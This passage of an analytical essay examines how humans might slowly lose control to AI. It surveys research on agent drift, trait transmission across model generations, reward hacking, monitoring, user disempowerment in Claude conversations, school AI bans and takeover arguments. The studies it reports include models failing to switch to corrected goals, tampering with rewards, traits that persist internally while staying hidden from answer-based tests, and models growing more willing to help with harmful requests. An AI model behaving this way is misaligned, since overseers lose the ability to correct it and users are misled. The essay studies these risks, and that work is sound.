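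This weakness matters more for a slow loss of control than the good scores do, because a successor usually takes over work that its predecessors have already shaped, as the city's new adviser does with the budget. But inherited drift also depends on the task. When Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover test in a simulated emergency room, where agents only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered.

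Drift scores measure whether an agent follows its instructions, not whether it ends up doing something better or worse. In the emergency room setting, the agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Many people would prefer an agent that gave in to that pressure, even though the scores would count this as drift.

Copying past behavior can also make agents hard to correct. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the standing instructions after 15 rounds to set the opposite goal. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The same habit could therefore lead agents to continue a predecessor's mistakes and to ignore people who try to fix them.

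### Does drift within a run keep growing?

If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of ruining it, an agent will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this steady compounding a "useful null model" but not a confirmed law. Real runs tend to go either well or very badly. In Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear link to the agent running out of room for its history.

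A meltdown harms the business but is easy to notice, whereas the slow scenario requires errors so small that nobody bothers to fix them. An average over many runs doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. A 10% average loss could mean that every run lost about 10%, or that one run in ten lost everything and the rest lost nothing.

There is some direct evidence that small departures stop growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which stood in for an agent that keeps to its goal. At each turn of a conversation, they measured how differently each open model and GPT-4.1 would continue the same text. The gap moved up and down around a level that differed from model to model, rather than continuing to widen.

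In their explanation, new errors widen the gap, the rest of the conversation pulls the model back, and the gap settles where the two effects cancel, much as it levelled off in the calculation of a hundred successions. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, Dongre and colleagues estimated a resting level of 20.4, which fell to 17.6 when they reminded the model of its goal partway through. The reminders helped but left most of the gap, and for some models drift resumed afterwards. The evidence for a pull back towards the goal is thin. One of the two tests lasted only eight turns, and over such a short series even a quantity that wanders at random can look as if something is restraining it.

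*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much worse results, with task success falling from 87.3% to 50.6% and drift speeding up over time. But these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from running agents, and the simulation also set which answers counted as correct. The acceleration results from how Rath built the model, so it is a hypothesis to test rather than a finding about AI systems.

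Errors could also build up in an agent's memory, because many agents keep notes and repeatedly summarise them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After rewriting its note several times, the agent has recorded that the user loves very spicy food, and it recommends ghost pepper wings.

Lam and colleagues prove that regular corrections can limit how far such errors build up. If each rewrite of an agent's notes adds an error of at most *ε*, the total after *T* rewrites can reach *Tε*. If the agent corrects its notes against an unalterable record every *N* rewrites, the total stays below about *Nε*, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With an error of 0.1% per rewrite, the total could reach 50% after 500 rewrites, but checking every 50 would keep it near 5% or less. The proof assumes that every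 check works, and Lam and colleagues ran no experiments. They also warn that strict checks can reject real changes, such as a user's new address.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for security threats that build up across an agent's sessions. Slow corruption of an agent's memory could therefore go unmeasured.

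### Agents in groups

AI agents that keep their positions when tested alone may still change them when they interact. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) assigned agents opposing sides of a contested policy issue. In the five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. When agents could talk to one another, those running on GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, those on Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their camps. Changing sides after a discussion isn't necessarily a fault, but a developer who tested each agent alone would not have predicted it.

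*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes simulated groups in which ordinary members drifted towards a few extremists in three different patterns. In a financial-crisis scenario, the drift grew steadily over all five rounds. In an epidemic scenario, more than 96% of the drift happened in the first round, and then it nearly stopped. When the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ordinary members first moved 2.455 points towards the extremists but ended 0.738 points from where they began, so about 70% of the drift reversed.

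Even within one kind of experiment, errors can grow, level off or get corrected, depending on the model and the situation. We therefore can't assume that any one of these patterns is the general rule for AI systems.

### From one model to the next

An agent's run eventually ends, but training can pass its faults on to later models. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on those lists, which never mentioned cats, it sometimes picked up the obsession. So a developer can't reliably stop a trait from spreading by deleting every visible sign of it.

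In those experiments, the effect appeared only when the two models shared the same starting model or behaved very similarly. Nief and co-authors argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it comes from low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model.

The original experiments stopped after one step. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) continued for ten. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls and had it produce 30,000 lists of numbers. They removed any that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That copy wrote the lists for the next generation, and so on. The first model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal. The next generation did so in 55.6%, and the tenth in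 21.1%. The original model never did in 300 attempts.

After the first step, the preference lost about a tenth of its remaining strength per generation. The three chains were not typical, since Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting models because most of their lists would pass the filter. In a fourth chain, the first model answered mostly in words, so few of its lists were usable and the preference disappeared.

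The other finding is more worrying. Without its usual standing instructions, the tenth-generation model stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still leaned towards that of the owl-loving models on every question. Someone who tested only its answers under those conditions would have thought the trait was gone.

An owl preference is harmless, but Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits that included sycophancy, contempt for humanity and general misalignment. They trained a model to show a trait, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. When every generation started from the original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. A trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials that used documents as training data.

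Whether a trait grew could also depend on small changes in the setup. A superstitious optimism about luck grew when Roe and colleagues started it with 24 examples, but almost disappeared when they used 26. Models in which a trait did grow often became incoherent, and one eventually replied almost entirely in lucky emojis. Customers would notice such incoherence long before the trait spread through society.

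The result changed when Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer their predecessors' answers and let each generation continue from the last instead of starting from the original model. Traits then grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme, often with only a small loss of coherence. Starting each generation from the original model mostly prevented this, which suggests a practical safeguard. However, a company that always did this would also have to teach its models every improvement again.

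*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a counterexample in which nobody planted a bad trait. Safe models learned to reproduce the answers they would have given with an extra, harmless cue, and each trained model then served as the teacher for the next round. In two model families, Qwen3 and Phi-4, the models became steadily more willing to help with harmful requests, even though they trained only on their own safe answers.

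Faults could also cause a slow loss of control just by persisting. Roe and colleagues planted one trait at the start and tracked it, but a real succession could add a new fault at each step. If old faults persist and new ones push in the same direction, their combined effect grows even if no single fault gets stronger.

### What training rewards

New faults would push AI systems' behaviour in the same direction if something in training kept favouring them, as competition can in Lo and Zhao's model. Grading might do this, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score from a grader, which may not be what users or developers want.

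Uuk and colleagues found two independent studies in which models learned to get high scores without doing what their developers wanted. Some of this behaviour spread from simple tricks to tampering with the reward, and it persisted despite standard countermeasures. But models rarely did this, and nobody has confirmed that it would arise under natural conditions.

Users' preferences are another candidate. Roe and colleagues note that people may consistently favour flattery, optimism or warmth, and that companies often update their models using fresh data on what users prefer. The experiment in which traits reliably grew imitates this process by always ranking the latest model's answers above the original model's. It therefore shows what could happen if users kept rewarding a trait, but it doesn't show that they do.

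Either bias could recur in each generation without passing from one model to the next, because a developer who relies on similar graders or user ratings every time would create it again. Starting again from the original model might stop the bias from growing but wouldn't remove it.

### Finding faults and repairing them

Several of these experiments include a correction, such as a reminder, a fresh start or a better model taking over, but in each the researchers already knew what the fault was. None tested whether developers could discover an unknown fault in a line of models and train it out, which is what people would have to do in a slow loss of control.

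Some evidence about detecting errors is encouraging. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which coding agents showed measurable strain before they failed, so a monitor might be able to intervene early. In another study, three different AI monitors outperformed three copies of the same monitor by a factor of 2.4 with equal computing power. This fits Catalini and colleagues' concern that similar checkers miss the same errors, and it suggests that developers could improve oversight by combining different monitors, without using more computing power.

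But removing the bad examples from training data may not be enough. Chen and colleagues also report that models trained on records of agents at work became more misaligned if those agents had sometimes acted with hostile intent. This happened even when researchers deleted every hostile action before training.

Tests can also come too late. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and warn that such studies may keep lagging behind the most capable systems. If misalignment rises in the meantime, people won't know they need to fix it. Uuk and colleagues also judged that none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour.

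### What ten generations can tell us about a hundred

Laboratory chains of ten or twenty generations already correspond to several years of AI development at the present pace, but extending the results to a century is much harder. Suppose each generation adds a new 1% error in the same direction and passes on a fixed share of the error it inherited.

| Share of inherited error passed on | Total error after 10 generations | Total error after 100 generations |
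|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 98% | 9.1% | 43% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 102% | 11% | 312% |

The owl preference faded at roughly the rate in the top row. If harmful traits did the same, the total would level off without intervention. But the other three rows are almost indistinguishable after ten generations and very different by the hundredth. So an experiment lasting a few hours or a handful of generations can detect a fault that grows quickly, but it can't rule out one that grows slowly.

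Running many chains side by side would make a bias easier to detect. Suppose each succession shifts a model by 1% in a random direction and by another 0.2% in a fixed direction. In a single chain, the fixed shift takes about 100 generations to stand out. By then it has added up to 20%, while the random shifts have typically added up to 10%. Averaging ten separate chains cancels much of the randomness, so the fixed shift would stand out equally well by the tenth generation. This works only if the bias is the same in every chain and stays constant over time.

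A more informative experiment would combine both approaches, running perhaps twenty chains of small models for 100 generations. That means 2,000 rounds of training, which should be affordable with models as small as the one Vo and colleagues used. Each model would learn partly from its predecessor's output and partly from ratings by people who use the models for advice. Half the chains would start afresh each generation, and half would continue from the previous model.

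The researchers would keep the first model and a large set of judgments that the raters made before using any of the models. They would compare every later generation with both, and also with the raters' current opinions. If the models and the raters drifted together, only the comparison with the old judgments would reveal it.

The chains would also get different kinds of correction. Some would get none, some a fixed set of tests, and some new tests from a team that keeps looking for faults. Another team would secretly plant faults in some generations and record how many the testers found, and whether each repair still held ten generations later. Testers would need to examine the models' internal activity as well as their answers. They would also need to vary the standing instructions, because Vo and colleagues found a trait that showed up in one setting but not another.

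Small models of a fixed size would still make the testers' job too easy, because real AI generations become more capable and might get better at hiding faults. The researchers could make the models larger every ten generations, keep the testers' time and budget the same, and see whether the testers find a smaller share of the planted faults.

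## Are people giving up influence, and do they take it back?

Finding a fault in an AI system helps only if people can still act on it. They could gradually lose that ability by relying on AI until they can't manage without it. Evidence on whether this is happening comes from chatbot conversations, workplaces and schools, but most of it is about how people use AI rather than whether they could stop.

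### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, has looked for signs that its users are giving up their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, including Duvenaud, worked on the study.

It counts people as *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Suppose someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write to the planning office for them. If the letter misstates their position, they have acted against their values, even though they understood the facts and knew what they cared about.

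Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly disempower the user, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

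The table combines the study's figures with those in Anthropic's own summary of it.

| What the AI may distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI to judge right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
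| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Even if the categories didn't overlap, fewer than one in fifty conversations would be moderate or severe. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1% in those about software development. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs.

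Users seldom needed pushing to defer to Claude. They asked it what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to text a partner, and they usually accepted the answer. Some sent messages Claude had drafted word for word and regretted it, and some complained that "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but it stayed above average when they had apparently come to believe something false. People who don't know they have been misled won't feel the regret that can lead people to correct a mistake.

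Training AI on these ratings might reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will like and which developers use in training. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and let the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. Its choices did not much change how common such answers were, so this model would not have made the problem much worse, but would not have fixed it either.

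### Is it getting worse?

Sharma and colleagues tracked changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the share also rose within those topics.

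The increase may still come from changes in who rates conversations. Suppose 1,000 users each rate one conversation, 300 of them to complain about simple mistakes, and 30 of the other 700 conversations show disempowerment potential, which is 3% of the total. If Claude stops making simple mistakes and those 300 users stop leaving ratings, the same 30 conversations become 4.3% of the total, although nobody relies on Claude more than before. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 but had fallen by the end of the period.

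The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the same person became more dependent from one month to the next. It covers only Claude. It also misses anyone who regretted taking advice but never told Claude, so its counts of actual harm are probably too low.

Sharma and colleagues' study also provides little evidence about whether people could stop using AI. They don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. For example, they don't consider someone disempowered who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. By this definition, a council that gets the budget it wants isn't disempowered, even if nobody at city hall could write one without AI. This definition is sensible for studying a single conversation, but it leaves out much of what matters in a slow loss of control.

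The study's closest measure is its reliance scale, which runs from users who treat AI as one tool among many to users who say they can't get through the day without it. About 1 in 2,500 conversations reached the top of the scale. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. But the study removed purely technical conversations before rating the rest, so it might miss a programmer who could no longer write code without Claude.

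### From doing the work to checking it

About half of American workers said in January 2026 that they used AI, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026). Armstrong and Shah's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funded partly by Google, studied more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where the companies used generative AI, employees were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. One insurer, for example, planned to have field agents review an assessment put together by AI instead of searching the manuals themselves.

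This is a handover, but people have long supervised machines without losing control of them. Pilots have worked alongside autopilots since the 1950s, and machinists now oversee computer-controlled mills. Armstrong and Shah found that tools had no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. Some let beginners do more, while others needed at least as much expertise as before.

Companies also kept a good deal of control. They shelved some projects, and one technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but had scripted software answer them, because it couldn't predict what the model would write. This is evidence against the idea that competition forces every firm to hand over whatever it can to AI.

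Two other findings are less reassuring. Companies increasingly bought AI tools instead of building them, which gave them less reason to develop expertise in how the tools work. Some AI features were added to software that companies already used, so neither the companies nor their staff had any choice about adopting them. The study also covers an early stage, since companies began discussing AI agents only near its end.

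Supervision protects people's influence only while the supervisors pay attention and know the work. In a position paper described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that both conditions can fail. If an agent keeps asking someone for approval, that person may stop reading the requests, and long periods of automation may erode the skills needed to judge them. Something similar happened to the city's councillors when they began reading summaries. The paper doesn't measure how often these failures happen.

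Employment data don't yet show that AI is pushing people out on a large scale. Entry-level hiring has weakened in jobs that AI might do, but *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a study led by Morgan Frank which found that the decline began in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly half of the 16% fall had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors think the more likely causes were rising interest rates and technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those causes explain the early part of the fall better than the rest. Slightly more than half of the fall came after June 2023, when AI was more capable and more widely used.

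Jobs are an imperfect guide to influence, because someone can keep a job while approving decisions they no longer understand. Good employment figures also wouldn't rule out a later collapse like the one in Kulveit and colleagues' wage model.

### Schools that changed their minds

American schools have tried twice to remove AI from the classroom. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City followed in January 2023, but neither ban lasted. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot, according to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

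The latest attempt to take back influence has more supporters. In March 2026, New York's school district proposed rules that would have left most decisions about student AI use to individual teachers. It dropped the draft after an intense backlash, and in September it banned AI tools for students up to eighth grade, who are mostly under 14, and limited high schools to a list of approved tools. The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the district's total, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026). Los Angeles went further, barring all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on school devices. The decision surprised even the school board, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

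A coalition of New York teachers, parents and students, formed only the previous autumn, helped change policy in the country's largest school district in about a year. This supports Davidson's view that slow problems leave people time to respond. Jedlička says the bleaker scenarios leave out this kind of opposition.

But both measures last only one school year, and most other districts have avoided bans. The measures also mainly restrict students. New York put few limits on staff, who could come to depend on AI to plan lessons or run the schools even while the classroom ban is in place.

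Google then made it harder to refuse. Schools that don't want its AI-written summaries in search results will lose Google Search, according to Carrillo's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Los Angeles blocked the AI features anyway. According to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey's *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026), other districts are taking similar steps and may drop Google's products entirely unless Google gives them a permanent way to turn AI off. Dropping them would be a big change, because many American classrooms rely on Google's laptops and teaching software. By December, policymakers had joined district leaders in objecting, according to Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026).

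Before this dispute, Klein's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) had warned that switching off generative AI across a whole district might be impossible. The companies that Armstrong and Shah studied had the same trouble with features built into software they already used. In both cases, nobody had to persuade them to adopt AI, because refusing it meant giving up something else. A district can still refuse by switching to another search engine, but its power to refuse now depends partly on a supplier's decisions.

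### What voters want and what they can get

In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

People can want AI to slow down and still use it every day, since one person giving it up would not slow it. A law would apply to everyone, which makes politics the obvious way to correct course, but voters had little faith in politics. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

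AI became an election issue before the November 2026 midterms, with data centres prominent in major races (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters can see a data centre, so they can campaign against it much more easily than against a gradual rise in the number of decisions that officials approve without reading. The changes that matter most in a slow loss of control may therefore not become as prominent in elections.

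Voters also showed little sign of letting AI choose for them. In the same poll, 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. That 10% could still change a close election if the advice all leaned the same way, but the poll didn't measure how much weight people gave the advice.

These cases suggest that people push back when they can see a use of AI and dislike it. The conversation study found that people often like the exchanges most likely to mislead them, so a gradual and pleasant change is harder to correct than the use of chatbots in a primary school.

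### Measuring whether people could stop

Most of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP or of major corporate decisions, track how much people use AI, not whether they could stop. A society that uses AI for only a few essential things could be less able to stop than one that uses it for nearly everything.

The cost of going back to human decisions would be a more direct measure. Suppose the invented city's finance office used to cost $3 million a year, and the AI adviser costs $300,000. If the office could still do the work, the city would give up $2.7 million a year in savings by going back, but it would be no worse off than before it bought the adviser. If the office has closed and rebuilding it would cost $9 million and take two years, the city has lost an ability it once had. The cost and time of rebuilding are a better sign of dependence than the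 lost savings, which grow whenever AI gets cheaper, even if nobody forgets how to do the work.

Governments could also track the share of decisions that people can still overrule, counting only those that somebody has time to examine. If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and staff can examine 50, they can meaningfully overrule 5%, even if the law lets them overrule any decision. If the system's workload grows tenfold and the staff doesn't grow, the share falls to 0.5%.

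The number of AI decisions that people overrule is harder to interpret, because a low number could mean that the decisions are reliable or that nobody is checking them. Auditors could tell the difference by secretly planting errors and counting how many the staff catch.

The table compares two invented offices.

| Measure | Tax office | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made by AI | 90% | 30% |
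| Planted errors that staff catch | 85% | 20% |
| Time for people to take over all the work | 2 weeks | 3 years |
| What the office loses if it refuses the AI | Nothing else | Its records system |

The benefits office is in much more trouble than the tax office, since its staff miss most errors and would need years before they could run it themselves. Someone judging by a survey of AI use would worry about the tax office instead.

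An organisation could switch off its AI for one week a year to see what people can still do without it. This would be a better test than a questionnaire. It would be expensive, and hospitals or power grids would have to run the test on copies of their systems, but it would also give staff some practice at working without AI.

Los Angeles has in effect begun a year-long drill in switching off AI in its classrooms. Officials could record what teachers had to change, how much it cost, which other software stopped working and how many schools asked for the AI back. They could repeat the drill every few years. If each one took longer and cost more than the last, people would be losing the power to stop using AI, even if everyone was happy with it.

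## Would it take centuries, and can choices made now still matter then?

Suppose that every five years Los Angeles repeats its drill for switching off AI. At the present pace, 5 to 20 generations of AI would pass between drills. If AI companies replaced their models every week, about 260 generations would pass.

A slow loss of control happens on several timescales at once. Budgets and elections follow the calendar. Skills and memories follow human generations, because they mostly disappear when people retire or die. Faults that one AI system passes to the next follow AI generations. Lo and Zhao count 25 to 120 AI generations in each human generation. They get the lower figure by assuming one-year AI generations and 25-year human ones, and the higher figure by assuming three-month AI generations and 30-year human ones.

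A process can be slow by one of these clocks and fast by another. In the invented city, each adviser puts 2% less than its predecessor into things like flood walls. If the council compares this spending after ten years with the original budget, the size of the drop will depend on how often the supplier replaced the adviser.

| Time between successions | Successions in ten years | Spending lost by the review |
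|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 18% |
| 3 months | 40 | 55% |
| 1 week | About 520 | Almost all |

These figures assume that every succession adds the same error. A weekly update might change the adviser much less than a yearly replacement does. If each update added only 1/52 as much error, the city would lose spending no faster than it would with yearly replacements. Shorter AI generations are therefore most dangerous where the handover between systems itself causes errors.

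A faster decline also means that more people remember what was lost. The city's residents had grown up without the archive, so they didn't miss it. With a new adviser every three months, half the spending would be gone in about nine years, and most people who had used the archive would still be around to object. The council would have less time to act, but more people would be urging it to, unless the advisers had also changed what those people wanted.

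Some changes take many AI generations. Lo and Zhao show that a rare lineage with faster growth needs, on average, at least ln(1/*z*)/*d* AI generations to catch up with a common one. Here *z* is its starting size relative to the common lineage, and *d* is its growth advantage per AI generation. A lineage that starts a thousandth as common and grows 1% faster needs about 690 generations. That is roughly 170 years if AI generations last three months, but 13 years if they last a week. Small differences in growth also explain why some of their simulated populations took 12 to 45 human generations to settle.

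Shorter AI generations could even help people keep their skills, because in Lo and Zhao's model, more people keep the ability to work without AI when they are more likely to need it. Suppose AI has a 0.5% chance of a serious failure in each AI generation. The chance of at least one failure per human generation is then 12% if that period spans 25 AI generations and 45% if it spans 120. But if failures come from storms or wars, shorter AI generations make no difference, because the risk depends on how many years pass.

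### Could AI compress centuries into decades?

In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill assumes that AGI is reasonably likely within our lifetimes and would make technology advance explosively. Within years or decades, society would then pass through many of the developments that could lock in its future. In August 2025 he cited a forecast from the site Metaculus that put the chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition, at 77%.

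Economic growth affects the timing as much as AI generations do. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might live comfortably for a long time without much influence. He expects the frightening phase to come later, once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy runs short. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use could double between 12 and 13 times before it matched the sunlight. That would take about 300 years if energy use grew by 3% a year, or about 13 years if it doubled every year.

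The best recent evidence on the pace of AI comes from the companies that build it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the *pretraining loss* of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

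This doesn't mean that AI overall is improving seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released a similar curve for Anthropic and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from later training. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

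gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. Such a backlog can produce a sharp improvement only once.

METR also studied Anthropic from the inside, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

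In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling would imply:

1. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better algorithms take both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up algorithms by a factor of *n* takes *n*² times the labour, which here means four to nine times.
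3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure today may be nearer ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. If the acceleration feeds on itself, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that the speed-up is feeding on itself. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason before answering. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025. On this reading, each company got a single boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's came later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures showed none. OpenAI's loss data count somewhat against nostalgebraist, since they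 show a separate speed-up in 2026 that reinforcement learning can't explain, though gw's backlog could.

Some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, so AI researchers with fixed computing power would discover less than past progress suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, judges this a real but probably small obstacle. AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but it is much less certain that each speed-up will cause a bigger one.

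### Why institutions might take longer

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. A hospital or ministry can't adopt a better model in a day, as a laboratory can. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect law, safety requirements and habit to slow AI in a similar way, and they expect people to stay in charge by moving into jobs supervising it.

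The companies that Armstrong and Shah studied fit this picture, since they shelved some of their AI projects. The comparison with electricity is weaker for AI features that arrive in an update to software an organisation already uses, because no one has to rebuild a factory to get them.

AI also improves unevenly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on research tasks for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some work but did worse at work that requires judgement. The models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

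This unevenness supports the case for slow adoption, but it also means AI might speed up production and research long before it gets much better at helping people notice that something has gone wrong. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can automatically check whether a society has drifted from what its members want. Christiano describes the same imbalance in his measurement story.

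Slow adoption gives people more elections in which to change course, but that doesn't make it safe, because after a century everyone who remembers the starting point will have died. The evidence from 2026 concerns how fast two companies improve their models, not how fast governments hand decisions to AI, so a handover lasting several decades remains plausible. One lasting many centuries is less plausible, because AI research and economic growth would both have to stay near their present pace, or institutions would have to resist them for a very long time.

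### If a takeover comes first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) think AI would kill everyone before a slow decline could happen. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI companies grow their systems instead of designing them part by part, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. A system much smarter than people would pursue those goals with resources that people need to live, and people couldn't stop it. They also couldn't learn from the failure and try again, because it would have killed them. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claim that life on Earth will end if the companies succeed in their current plans.

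A review in Lawfare names three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A slow loss of control requires a fairly hopeful answer to at least one of the first two, because people have to survive alongside very capable AI for a long time. It could also begin in the period the third question covers, when AI systems are useful but not yet superhuman.

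The slow scenario still matters if the risk of takeover is large, though it matters less. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance, and people have a 30% chance of losing control slowly if they avoid it. The overall chance of a slow loss is then 24%, higher than the chance of takeover. If alignment research removed the risk of takeover and changed nothing else, the chance of a slow loss would rise to 30%, because more futures would last long enough for it to happen. If the risk of takeover were instead 95%, the chance of a slow loss would be only 1.5%. Treating the slow scenario as a minor concern is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view of takeover, but not with a 20% estimate of that risk.

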